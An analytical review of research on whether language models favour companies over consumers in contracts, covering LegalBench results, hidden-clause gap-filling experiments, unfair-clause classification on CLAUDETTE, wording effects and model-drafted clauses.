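Kolt's questions are now part of *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of about 160 tasks that lawyers and researchers assembled to test language models on legal reasoning. Its consumer-contracts task contains Kolt's 200 original questions and the 200 rewordings.

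Models have improved a lot on the collection as a whole. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's public leaderboard, *LegalBench* (2026), with 88.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 88.3%. GPT-3.5, a successor to the model that Kolt tested, scored 64.4%. Vals AI describes the overall score as largely saturated because the best models now score so close together.

We can learn little about consumer clauses from these totals. Vals AI breaks the results down by type of reasoning, and the best models score about 92% on spotting legal issues and 84% on analysing legal arguments. It doesn't list a separate score for the consumer-contracts task or split the answers by whom the clause favours. If every task counts equally, a model whose accuracy on consumer contracts fell from 100% to 60% would lose only a quarter of a point overall. Scores on single tasks can also be far from the average.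 In the original *LegalBench* tests, GPT-4 scored 100% at recognising clauses that ban soliciting the other party's customers, but only about 70% at judging whether an insurance policy covers a claim. The insurance score also doesn't show whether the errors favoured insurers or policyholders.

Even a high score on the consumer-contracts task itself would only limit the possible gap between a model's accuracy on pro-company and pro-consumer questions, without showing that the gap had gone. The table below shows the possible gaps for Kolt's original 200 questions. The third column gives the gap if a model's errors fall across the three groups of questions in the same proportions as GPT-3's did. The last column gives the gap if as many errors as possible are on pro-consumer questions.

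| Overall accuracy | Wrong answers | Gap if errors fall as GPT-3's did | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% (GPT-3) | 46 | 24 points | 100 points |
| 88.5% | 23 | 12 points | 51 points |
| 95% | 10 | 5 points | 22 points |
| 99% | 2 | 1 point | 4 points |

A model with 95% accuracy could therefore have almost as large a gap as GPT-3 if all ten of its errors were on pro-consumer clauses, though a gap of around five points or none seems more likely. A model with 99% accuracy makes too few errors to have much of a gap on questions like these. Harder contracts could still reveal a gap, because a model that falls back on the usual pattern when unsure will do so only on clauses that are difficult for it. Kolt's questions are short, the excerpt always contains the answer, and nearly all of them may be easy for current models.

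Kolt wrote new questions so that GPT-3 could not have memorised them, but the questions and answers have now been online for years, and current models may well have trained on them. A convincing repeat would need new questions about less familiar contracts, several lawyers classifying the clauses independently, and many more than 45 pro-consumer questions. If a model gets 95% of the pro-company questions right and 90% of the pro-consumer ones, a test would need over 400 questions of each type to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

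## What does a model assume when a contract is silent?

The answers to Kolt's questions were always in the contract excerpt. Real contracts often leave a question open, and a model that answers anyway has to get the missing term from outside the contract. Arbel and Hoffman tested this and found that leading models are very good at guessing a missing term when it is conventional, and much worse when it isn't. They didn't measure whether this tendency toward conventional terms favours the party that drafts the contract, which probably depends on the kind of contract.

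### Hiding a clause and asking for it back

Courts also fill gaps in contracts. If a contract ties its price to an index that disappears, a judge may supply a new term, usually by asking what the parties would have agreed. Nobody can check the judge's answer, because the parties never wrote one down. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem by hiding a clause that the parties had written in signed contracts. The idea comes from machine learning, where developers train some models by deleting words from a text and scoring the model's guesses.

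One of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts is between a talent agency and the rapper Polo G. The hidden clause gives the agency its commission even if the show never happens, unless the agency was grossly negligent. They made up a dispute that this clause would settle, in which the artist slips, gets hurt and cancels. Readers saw the rest of the contract, with the names changed, and chose one of four answers: the agency gets nothing because there was no show, nothing because a medical emergency cancels all payments, its full commission, or part of it. Under the hidden clause, the right answer is the full commission. The rest of the contract contained a strong clue, since another section states that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission.

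The second contract is between a law firm and an injured worker. The day after signing, the worker accepts $60,000 from the employer without telling the lawyers. Under the hidden clause, the worker still owes the firm its full percentage, about $20,000. In the third contract, a tea company tells its bottle manufacturer it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets the manufacturer charge for bottles it made because of a forecast.

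Six models chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 59% for 48 lawyers and judges and 55% for 465 lay readers. Random guessing would score 25%. The models' scores ranged from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The differences between lawyers, law students and lay readers were not statistically significant.

The bottle contract was the hardest for the models, which did no better on it than lay readers. Lawyers did worse than lay readers. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong assumed the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a common arrangement but not the one these companies had made. A follow-up question was about the price the manufacturer could charge. None of the 84 model runs that reached this question got it right, and 81 gave the contract price, which is prominent in the contract's first section. The hidden clause allowed the current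 market price, or the cost of materials plus storage.

### How much comes from the contract itself?

A model could do well on this test without using the contract's text, by relying on what such contracts usually provide. To check for this, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract, with a model's help, to favour the other side. They also asked the questions with only the contract's title.

| What the models saw | Correct |
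|---|---|
| The original contract | 88% |
| The contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the title | 68% |

A model that ignored the text would do badly on the rewritten contracts, because the answer it would usually expect is now wrong. The models therefore did use the text, but they often gave the original answer even when the text no longer supported it. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the particular contract's wording.

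When the models saw only the title, their accuracy fell almost to chance on the artist's contract but did not fall at all on the other two. The law firm's contract is the most interesting of the three because it is between a repeat player and a one-shot player. The models usually predicted that the injured worker would owe the full fee, which is what the firm had written. It is less clear that a court would enforce the clause, because it also barred the worker from settling without the firm's consent, and American rules of professional conduct leave the decision to settle to the client. The test counts the firm's term as the correct answer whether or not it is enforceable.

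One explanation is that the models could guess the answers from the questions alone. In a separate pilot with 60 contracts, models that read only a description of the dispute picked the winning side 76% of the time, and adding the contract raised this to 82%. Arbel and Hoffman then looked at difficult disputes in a larger set of 145 contracts. They counted a dispute as difficult for one model if the other two models had mostly failed it without the contract. On these disputes, accuracy rose from 26% without the contract to 49% with it. Chance is 50%, so the models shared a wrong expectation without the contract, and reading it only raised their accuracy to about chance. Arbel and Hoffman chose this analysis after seeing the results and call it exploratory.

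### Unusual terms in 119 recent contracts

Three contracts are too few to generalize from, so Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, nearly all in 2025 and 2026. They hid one important clause in each and had a model that wasn't being tested write the disputes and answer options. The six tested models were right 87% of the time. Memory can't explain this, at least for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because companies filed 112 of the contracts after those models' training data ended, and both did just as well on these.

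Accuracy was highest for contracts that follow a template and lowest for terms that parties tend to negotiate.

| Contract or clause type | Correct |
|---|---|
| Promissory notes | 98% |
| Securities and subscription agreements | 96% |
| Credit facilities | 95% |
| Employment agreements | 76% |
| Registration rights | 67% |
| Indemnification | 61% |

The most important result is that the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the market or legal default, and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the default. For example, one clause that reversed the default let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent, which is usually required.

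These percentages fit a split of 97 conventional clauses and 22 reversed ones. The six models therefore made 132 predictions about reversed clauses, of which 53 were wrong. All six models failed on the same five contracts that reversed a default, which accounts for 30 of the 53 errors. They were right about 77% of the time on the other 17 reversed clauses, so the large overall gap depends heavily on those five contracts.

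Even so, all six models missed five of the contracts. If they made errors independently, each at the average rate of about one in eight, the chance of finding even one such contract would be about 1 in 2,000. Some contracts are harder than others, which would explain part of the overlap. But the models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. All six chose the same one on two of the five contracts, and at least four did on the other three.

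A model also classified the clauses by whether they reversed a default. Arbel and Hoffman treat the result as suggestive for this reason, and note that even experts might disagree about the classification. The test may also be circular, because if models tend to treat the same terms as normal, the classifying model may label a clause unusual for the same reason the other models failed to predict it. Having a group of lawyers classify the clauses without seeing the models' answers would be a better test.

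### Why a careful reader would also get unusual terms wrong

A model that reasons well can still be less accurate on unusual terms. Suppose that 80 of 100 licences require the owner's consent before the licensee can pass on its rights, and 20 don't. A phrase elsewhere in the contract appears in 12 of the 20 unusual licences and 16 of the 80 ordinary ones. A reader who finds the phrase in a licence with a missing consent clause should still guess that consent is required. That guess will be right for 16 of the 28 licences containing the phrase and wrong for the other 12, all of which are unusual.

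Even a model that weighs the evidence perfectly will make most of its errors on unusual terms. The results on the reversed contracts suggest that the models also give too little weight to the text, although a perfect reader might not have scored 100% on those contracts either. The cause of an error makes little difference to the parties, because a licensee who gave something up to avoid the consent requirement will lose that benefit if a court relies on the model's prediction.

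### When a conventional default is a partisan one

A tendency to assume conventional terms is partisan only if those terms favour one kind of party. Assuming that a licensee needs consent favours the owner of the rights, but the owner could be a large company or a lone inventor. In another contract, the conventional term might protect the smaller business. Arbel and Hoffman don't report which side the models' errors favoured. Most of the contracts they used were between businesses, so some errors may well have favoured one side and some the other.

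Conventions in consumer contracts are more consistent. If a model used the usual term to fill gaps in software licences like the ones Marotta-Wurgler studied, it would favour the seller nearly every time, even if it had no tendency to take sides. Filling gaps this way may also explain GPT-3's errors on the clauses that protect consumers.

Arbel and Hoffman's classification combines the market's usual term and the law's default rule in a single category, which works well when the two agree, but in leases they often don't. Most private leases in the Philadelphia study exempted the landlord from liability for negligence, although the law makes the landlord liable. If a lease is silent on the point, a model that fills the gap with the market's usual term will favor the landlord, while one that uses the law's default rule will favor the tenant. The 93.6% and 59.8% figures don't show which term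 a model would use.

Silence is also informative in a way that a hidden clause isn't. Participants in the experiments knew that a clause existed, whereas the drafter of a silent contract could have included a disclaimer and didn't. The drafter may have forgotten or been content with the legal rule, but in either case there is little reason to assume a disclaimer. Under a related rule, *contra proferentem*, courts read unclear terms against the party that drafted them. A model that treated a silent lease like one with a clause blacked out would overlook these reasons not to favor the drafter.

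For a more direct test, researchers could hide a clause that favours the company in some consumer contracts and one that protects the customer in others, then count which side the model's wrong answers favour. They would also need contracts that are actually silent, and would need to ask separately what the law provides and what the drafter probably wrote. Predicting a term is different from approving of it, and Arbel's simulated judgments of hidden fees test approval more directly.

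### Should courts fill consumer contracts this way?

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can challenge. The party relying on it would disclose the model, its version, the exact prompt and the settings, and the other side could run its own query. They think the case for this is strongest in commercial contracts.

Arbel and Hoffman accept that consumer contracts are harder cases. Asking what the parties would have bargained for makes little sense when nobody bargained and the customer didn't read the text. Concerns about fairness and weak consent also make the parties' supposed intentions less important. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that filling gaps with a model may produce answers that benefit firms.

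In defence, Arbel and Hoffman argue that the alternative, asking what consumers reasonably expect, may be no better because one-sided contracts have already shaped those expectations. Measuring them also takes an expensive survey, and they expect the cost to put consumers at a further disadvantage. A model is cheaper, and a consumer's lawyer can run the same query and dispute the result.

This is a fair point against surveys, but courts can also apply the law's default rule, which requires no survey, or read the contract against its drafter. Arbel and Hoffman also see an advantage in letting courts base their decisions on the text of the form and what it implies about the missing term. For a one-sided form, this looks more like a disadvantage. If a lease has nine clauses that favour the landlord, the best prediction is probably that a tenth would too. A tenant with a worse lease would then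 get worse treatment on the points the lease doesn't cover.

Arbel and Hoffman also propose that parties name a model in the contract, as they now name the state whose law applies. Two companies could both run the chosen model before signing, see how it would fill the gaps and negotiate over anything they disliked. In a consumer contract, only the company is likely to do this. The company could test several models on its contract and name the one that produced the most favorable answers, an advantage of the kind Galanter expects repeat players to have. The choice of model might matter even without this testing. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests inherently shape language models and make them unreliable for judging language. Arbel and Hoffman recommend their clause for commercial parties who can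 bargain over it. For unusual one-off deals, they would let courts use a model only if the parties had agreed to it.

### What the critics object to

The main critics are Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein. Their *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) responds to an earlier article by Arbel and Hoffman, who asked models what disputed wording in real contracts meant. It argues that models' answers change for irrelevant reasons, and that nobody has shown that the answers measure legal meaning.

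Their best example of the first problem is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the date when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman's OpenAI model gave "second" a probability of about 95% and "first" less than 1%. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later OpenAI model the same question, it rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second". But the later model favoured the first filing only when its own sentence began by referring to "the filing", and favoured the second when it began with "the date of the filing". When they made the question multiple-choice, the later model almost always picked option A, whichever answer that was. A version of Claude also favoured A, so two models can agree for reasons that have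 nothing to do with the contract.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also tested whether the phrasing of a question changes a model's answer. A judge had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which could decide whether an insurance policy covered an accident. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 this question 1,000 times in the judge's formal wording and 1,000 times in casual, ungrammatical English. It answered the formal version "yes" 12% of the time, "no" 8% of the time and "maybe" otherwise. It answered the casual version "yes" 7% of the time and "no" 42% of the time. This is worrying because a "no" favours the insurer, and people without lawyers are more likely to write casually. However, the test covered only one question and an old model, and the effect could go the other way on a different policy.

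Jonathan Choi found similar instability on a larger scale. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that Arbel and Hoffman had tried 20 rewordings of each of five scenarios in an earlier article, and that Choi tried 2,000 of each and concluded that the models were unreliable.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi's scenarios came from the most contested appeals, and that the models had to answer without reasoning first. By their calculation from Choi's figures, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of rewordings in two of the scenarios and in 2% to 9% in a third. In the other two, its verdicts split almost evenly. They add that people are inconsistent too. In one part of Choi's study, the models' answers were about as far from the average human answer (20 to 24 points) as a typical person's was (21 to 23 points).

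The newer experiments answer some of these criticisms. Arbel and Hoffman shuffled the options in the three-contract study and balanced the position of the right answer in the larger one, so a habit of picking option A can't explain the high scores. Hiding a clause also partly answers the objection by Grimmelmann and colleagues that "no experiment can determine whether a generative method yields correct results", because the hidden clause provides a correct answer to score against. But that answer only establishes what the parties wrote. It can't settle what a court should do about a term they never wrote, or whether the law would allow it.

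The argument about consistency also leaves out the problem that matters most for consumers, which is that a model could be consistent, however anyone worded the question, by filling every silent lease with the landlord's usual term. Consulting several models wouldn't help much if they all supplied the same term. Arbel and Hoffman say that because models' errors are strongly correlated, a panel of models replicates an answer without independently verifying it. Human judges are also drawn to familiar terms, as the lawyers in the bottle dispute were, but a tenant may lose before one judge while a neighbour wins before another. If every court used the same few models, both tenants could lose for the same reason.

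Grimmelmann and colleagues are more hopeful about tasks whose results people can check. They suggest, for example, that courts could use AI to find common but invalid clauses in leases from a particular place, after testing it against a curated set of similar leases. Finding such clauses would help the Massachusetts tenant more than a prediction of what leases usually contain.

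## Do models treat a common term as a fair or enforceable one?

A chatbot that predicts that a lease will exempt the landlord from liability harms the Massachusetts tenant only if it infers that the exemption is fair or binding. Experiments suggest that models distinguish fairness from enforceability fairly well but tend, as ordinary people do, to predict that courts will enforce whatever a contract says. When asked to pick out unfair clauses, models mostly err against the company by flagging too many, though their answers can change a great deal with the wording of the question.

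### A fee hidden in the fine print

Arbel ran the most direct experiment in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeating a study of human participants with language models in their place. The original study, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud*, described a man called William who finances a car. The salesperson and a flyer both promise a payment plan without fees. William signs the contract without reading it and later discovers that it allows a $2.99 fee on every payment, adding up to several hundred dollars. The story is based on a 2015 case in which a company settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and refunded its customers $1.5 million.

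Just under 60 lay people and a similar number of students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools rated three statements about William from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, with the share who agreed in brackets.

| Statement | Lay people | Legally trained people |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make William pay | 5.65 (84%) | 4.35 (51%) |
| William consented to the fees | 4.77 (62%) | 3.51 (38%) |
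| It is fair to make William pay | 3.26 (32%) | 2.79 (21%) |

The two groups hardly differed on fairness, but lay people were much surer that the contract would bind him. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call such people "intuitive contract formalists". The belief affects what people would do. In another of their experiments, 73% said they would simply pay the fee if the contract disclosed it, compared with 15% if it didn't, although the salesperson had lied in both versions.

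Arbel gave William's story to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. Each simulated respondent rated all three statements in random order. Each had a fresh session, so one respondent's answers couldn't influence another's. The models answered either in their usual voice or in the role of a particular person with an age, an income and political views.

All eight models ranked the statements in the same order as people did, with enforceability highest and fairness lowest. On average, the models' enforceability ratings were close to lay people's, with no significant difference, but their fairness ratings were significantly lower. The gap between "enforceable" and "fair" was therefore wider in the models than in lay people, where it was 2.4 points. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to the lay ratings than to the lawyers', but with so few models this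 could easily be chance.

Some of this is imitation, since a model told to play a homeowner with a high-school education ought to answer like one. But giving models these roles moved their average ratings only about a third of a point closer to lay people's on consent and fairness, and less on enforceability. A chatbot without a role would probably give similar ratings.

This result is partly reassuring because the models called the fee unfair, which they would not have done if they simply took written terms to be reasonable. But a model can help the drafter without approving of the term. A tenant who is told "that's unfair, but you signed it" has as little reason to pursue the claim as one who is told "that's standard".

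It is less clear whether the models were wrong about the law. The lawyers split almost evenly on whether a court would make William pay, and Arbel notes that some courts might not regard the practice as deceptive. A void lease clause would be a better test because the correct answer is known. It would also show whether models repeat the mistake of Furth-Matzkin's tenants, most of whom believed the void disclaimer.

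### How much weight models give to common practice

William's story leaves out whether such fees are common. Arbel did vary how common a behavior was in another experiment, which was about accidents rather than contracts. He repeated a study in which Christopher Jaeger asked people how negligent someone was for skipping a safety precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or only 10% of people take the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The table shows how far each change raised the negligence rating on a 21-point scale.

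| Change in the story | People | Models playing a role | Models in their usual voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, not 10% | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 (not significant) | 4.4 | 6.8 |

In the accident cases, common practice affected the models' ratings nearly twice as much as people's. Courts accept common practice as evidence of reasonable care but don't treat it as decisive. If models gave it as much weight in contracts as in the accident cases, telling a model that most landlords use a clause would make it rate the clause as considerably more reasonable. Researchers could test this by showing models the same lease clause and varying only whether they say that 10% or 90% of leases contain it. The accident results are a reason to expect an effect but a poor guide to its size, since Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying which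 factors matter to people than at estimating how much they matter.

A third experiment is evidence against a general bias toward sellers. It repeats a study by Roseanna Sommers in which a customer buys something only because a shop clerk falsely tells him the purchase will earn reward points. People rated his consent at 4.7 out of 7, while the models rated it at 2.4. Arbel speculates that post-training made the models stricter about consent.

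### One number where people give many

Models also differ from people in how much their answers vary. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 legally relevant quantities, such as how long a building project may overrun. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving a number without reasoning. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, as the models did, and the rest gave the ideal amount.

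The models' typical answers were generally within the range of people's. But the spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, mostly because the models' answers were closer together. Almost all the models, whichever company built them, answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a flat for repairs. At least half of the models' answers for the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park were exactly $50, while half of people's were at least $75 away from the middle answer. The models varied more than people did on some questions, such as how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation.

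The law often asks for "reasonable" notice rather than a fixed number of hours because circumstances differ. A burst pipe can't wait a day, while replacing a kitchen might call for a week's warning. Patel and colleagues observe that the models turn this flexible standard into a fixed rule. A fixed number could favour either side, but in this case people tended to want more notice than the models' number, so it favours landlords.

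Several other differences also favoured companies. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car manufacturer spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

The models also tended to accept higher interest rates on loans and larger errors in a used car's stated mileage. But they allowed smaller extra costs on a $10,000 building contract and fewer data breaches at a technology company. Patel and colleagues call their finding that the models favor companies preliminary, because they hadn't designed the questions to test for this.

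The models also gave the government more time to detain an immigrant before deportation, with a median of 90 days compared with people's 10. American immigration law normally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, so many models may simply have repeated the legal figure. Their 12 months for the employment restriction could similarly have come from employment contracts. If so, the models gave the usual term when asked for the reasonable one, as the hypothesis predicts. Checking this would require comparing their numbers with those in real contracts and statutes, but this study compared them only with people's answers.

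### Missed clauses and false alarms

There is much more evidence on whether models can spot unfair terms when told to look for them. Most of it uses CLAUDETTE, a collection of clauses from online platforms' terms of service that legal experts labelled by hand. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 20,417 clauses from 50 contracts. The experts originally marked each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair, but researchers now usually merge the last two labels. Each unfair clause also falls into one or more of nine categories, such as arbitration or content removal. Only about one clause in ten is unfair.

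The labels follow the EU's test of unfairness, but they are experts' opinions, not court rulings, and some are debatable. For example, Yelp's statement that customers use other companies' products at their own risk is labeled fair, while TikTok's right to close an account "in accordance with the terms" is labeled unfair, although the user can also close it at any time.

A model that labels an unfair clause as fair errs in favour of the company that drafted it, while one that labels a fair clause as unfair errs against the company. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it doesn't show which one a model makes more often. A model that called every clause fair would be right about 89% of the time but would miss every unfair clause.

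*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models zero-shot, meaning without training them on any examples. The test had 103 unfair clauses and 839 fair ones, and the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Unfair clauses missed | Fair clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 (11%) | 222 (26%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (10%) | 197 (23%) |
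| o1-mini | 8 (8%) | 232 (28%) |
| o3-mini | 9 (9%) | 126 (15%) |
| o4-mini | 10 (10%) | 170 (20%) |

All five models made far more errors against the company than in its favor. This is partly because the test has eight times as many fair clauses as unfair ones, but the percentages in brackets, which adjust for that, are also higher for errors against the company. A model that took the drafter's terms as its standard of fairness would err more often in the company's favor.

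However, Juttu and colleagues pushed the models in this direction by telling them to act as an expert in consumer rights and listing types of clause to treat as unfair, including those that limit the company's liability or let it change the terms on its own. The results therefore show that models can find most unfair clauses when told what to look for, but a tenant who pastes in a lease and asks what it means doesn't provide such a list.

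The false alarms are also weak evidence that models favor consumers. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, also found more false alarms than misses on CLAUDETTE clauses when a model was given only the official policy. They explain that classifiers often rely on keywords and mislabel lawful clauses as unfair, such as descriptions of what a service covers or termination clauses that apply to both sides. A model that flags a clause because it contains the word "terminate" isn't judging whether the clause is fair. Written rules for such borderline cases reduced the errors. False alarms can even help the drafter if a user who gets 30 warnings about one contract stops reading them.

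Juttu and colleagues also fine-tuned six smaller models by training them further on clauses the experts had labeled. Half of the clauses in this test were unfair, so its false alarms are easier to compare as a share of the fair clauses. The percentages below are approximate because they come from the published scores.

| Fine-tuned model | Unfair clauses missed | Fair clauses flagged |
|---|---|---|
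| BERT | 11% | 11% |
| DistilBERT | 11% | 11% |
| SaulLM-7B (trained on legal text) | 3% | about a third |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48% | 6% |
| LLaMA-3B | 40% | 44% |
| LLaMA-7B | 42% | 42% |

BERT, a small model from 2018, missed about as many unfair clauses as GPT-4o did and raised fewer false alarms. SaulLM-7B missed the fewest unfair clauses, even though it was trained on 19 million legal documents and so might seem the most likely to absorb drafters' norms. Its further training on the experts' labels may have overridden any bias it had picked up from those documents, so we can't infer much about how it would have answered before that training.

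Only TinyLlama-1.1B clearly erred in the company's favour. It missed nearly half of the unfair clauses and rarely flagged a fair one. About 89% of the clauses it flagged were unfair, but that figure doesn't reflect the unfair clauses it missed. TinyLlama is also a very small model, and a general tendency not to flag clauses would produce the same numbers as a bias toward companies.

### When the wording decides the verdict

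In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested whether models, like people answering surveys, tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. He put 7,595 questions from legal texts to five models in several wordings. One task used 755 clauses from German consumer contracts. Lawyers had marked 37 of these clauses as void, meaning they thought a consumer could successfully challenge them in court. In the neutral wording, Braun asked the model to assess the clause and answer "void" or "valid". In the yes/no wording, he asked "Is the clause void?"

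| Model | Called void, neutral | Called void, yes/no | Void clauses missed, neutral | Void clauses missed, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 444 | 34 | 11 | 33 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 592 | 233 | 2 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 413 | 372 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 143 | 159 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 132 | 283 | 24 | 18 |

Llama 3.1 8B judged the same clauses differently depending on how the question was worded, so we can't safely infer a bias for or against companies from either wording alone. With the neutral wording, it called 59% of the companies' clauses void, which could suggest a bias against them. With the yes/no wording, it missed 33 of the 37 void clauses, which could suggest a bias in their favour. GPT-4o moved the other way and called more than twice as many clauses void with the yes/no wording. With only 37 void clauses, small differences in the number missed may be due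 to chance, but the changes in the total number of clauses called void are too large for that.

Braun also used 3,453 clauses from Polish consumer contracts, about two-thirds of them labelled abusive. GPT-4o classified 1,499 of the 3,453 as abusive with the neutral wording, 1,082 with the yes/no wording and 1,955 when Braun asked whether it agreed that the clause was abusive. The models' accuracy on the Polish clauses was often below 50%, possibly because of a problem with the labels or the questions, but the counts still show how much wording alone can change the verdicts.

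Only the English results showed a consistent direction. Compared with a neutral choice, yes/no questions led all five models to choose the option equivalent to "no" more often, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five also leaned toward "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed with a statement, so the pattern wasn't a tendency to disagree, and the models sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers. The English tasks were mostly about what a text says, not whether it is fair, but the same habit could distort a test of fairness.

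Suppose a model answers "no" to 90% of yes/no questions, whatever the clause. It will seem to favour companies if researchers ask "Is this clause unfair?" and consumers if they ask "Is this clause fair?" Asking both questions about every clause would reveal the problem, because the model would usually answer "no" to both. A model that really favoured the drafter would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

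## Whom do the contracts that models write favour?

A model has to put the risk on somebody when it writes a clause, whereas its verdict on an existing clause can change with the wording of the question. In the examples researchers have published, models mostly put the risk on the customer, tenant or buyer. It is less clear whether they do this by default, because many of the prompts asked, or may have asked, for a clause that protects the other side.

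### Clauses rated by their worst defect

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, ran the largest test. They had four small, cheap models write 22 types of contract clause, such as warranties and termination clauses. Each prompt also targeted one of 34 ways for a clause to fail, and the contract was between a business and either another business, a consumer or a government. Each model received 2,244 prompts, and after a few failed attempts, 8,956 clauses remained to score.

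A panel of three models rated each clause from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including legal soundness, clarity and how the clause divides risk. A rating of 1 means ready to use, 2 generally safe, 3 ambiguous or risky, 4 problematic or possibly unenforceable, and 5 highly dangerous. The clause's final rating is the worst of its nine scores. For example, a clause that excludes liability even for fraud might score 4 on legal soundness and 1 on the other eight qualities. Its final rating would be 4, even though its average is 1.3.

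This rule suits contracts, since good grammar doesn't make a void clause valid, but it also makes bad ratings common. If a clause had an independent 3% chance of scoring 4 on each quality, 24% of clauses would be rated Level 4. So the absolute numbers in the table matter less than the differences between the rows.

| Contract between | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
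| A business and a consumer | 19.0% | 15.4% | 38.3% | 27.2% |
| Two businesses | 21.0% | 17.8% | 39.2% | 22.0% |
| A business and a government | 31.9% | 17.4% | 31.3% | 19.3% |

Only seven clauses in the study reached Level 5. The 5.2-point gap between consumer and business contracts amounts to roughly 155 clauses out of nearly 3,000 in each setting, which is too many to attribute to chance.

Narayanan and Singh report that the main weakness in the consumer clauses was that they shifted too much risk to the consumer, through broad disclaimers, weak remedies and rights for the company to change the deal on its own. One of their examples of a bad liability clause reads: "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances." This clause leaves the customer with the whole loss, even if the provider caused it deliberately. Their appendix quotes seven other problematic sentences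 that give a right or a duty to one named party, and all seven also favour the provider. In one, the user permanently gives up all legal claims.

### What the consumer gap measures

A clause can get a Level 4 rating without being one-sided, for example if it covers disputes but doesn't specify which court has jurisdiction. Narayanan and Singh don't report how many of the consumer clauses failed for each reason. They do give average scores on several qualities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model with the most high-risk clauses. It scored better on division of risk (2.31, where higher is worse) than on clarity (2.44) or compliance with regulations (2.53).

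The law is also stricter in the consumer setting. The same "as is" disclaimer may be lawful in a software sale to a company but conflict with consumer protection rules in a sale to a consumer. A model that wrote it in both contracts would get a worse rating for the consumer one without treating consumers any worse than businesses. Including it in the consumer contract would still be a fault, and one that the hypothesis predicts, because the model would be supplying commercial boilerplate to people whom the law protects from it.

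The results for individual models suggest that the stricter law need not produce a gap. The table shows the share of clauses at Level 4 or 5.

| Model | With consumers | Between businesses | With governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.7% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.9% | 25.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 31.3% | 22.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.9% | 25.7% | 24.8% |

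GPT-5.4 Nano had no consumer gap, while Qwen's was 8.5 points. GPT-5.4 Nano was also the best model overall, so the gap might shrink as models get better at adapting a clause to the law that governs it, but four models are too few to tell. All four are also lightweight versions that companies sell for high-volume work, so the strongest current models might show a smaller gap or none.

The panel of judges is another weak point. Human reviewers checked only about 10% of the clauses, and Narayanan and Singh don't report how often the reviewers agreed with the panel. In tests by Juttu and colleagues, models primed to look for particular kinds of term flagged many fair clauses as unfair. If the judges became stricter whenever a contract involved a consumer, some of the gap would come from the judging rather than the drafting. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also being tested, though its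 results rule out much bias in its own favour.

### Did the prompts ask for it?

Narayanan and Singh don't print their prompts or say which party the model was drafting for, so their published results can be read in two ways. The judges had to check whether each clause fitted the parties' roles in the scenario, so the prompts probably described those roles. If a typical prompt asked for a liability clause "for a software provider", the model was drafting on the provider's behalf, and its mistake was going further than consumer law allows. If the prompt described both parties neutrally, the same clause would show that the model favoured the provider by default.

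The choice of clause types also favours the provider to some extent. A limitation of liability protects whoever might otherwise have to pay, which in a service contract is usually the provider. Bans on reverse engineering and permission to train a product on customers' content also help the provider. A list that included refunds, notice of price rises and the right to delete one's data would probably have produced a different mix.

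Some types of clause could favour either party, and these are more informative. A warranty is a promise by the seller, yet the example of a bad warranty clause says the services are provided as they are, which is the opposite of a warranty. A clause about outages could promise the customer a refund, but the example lets the provider change the service whenever it likes. These examples were picked to illustrate failures, so they don't show what the models usually wrote.

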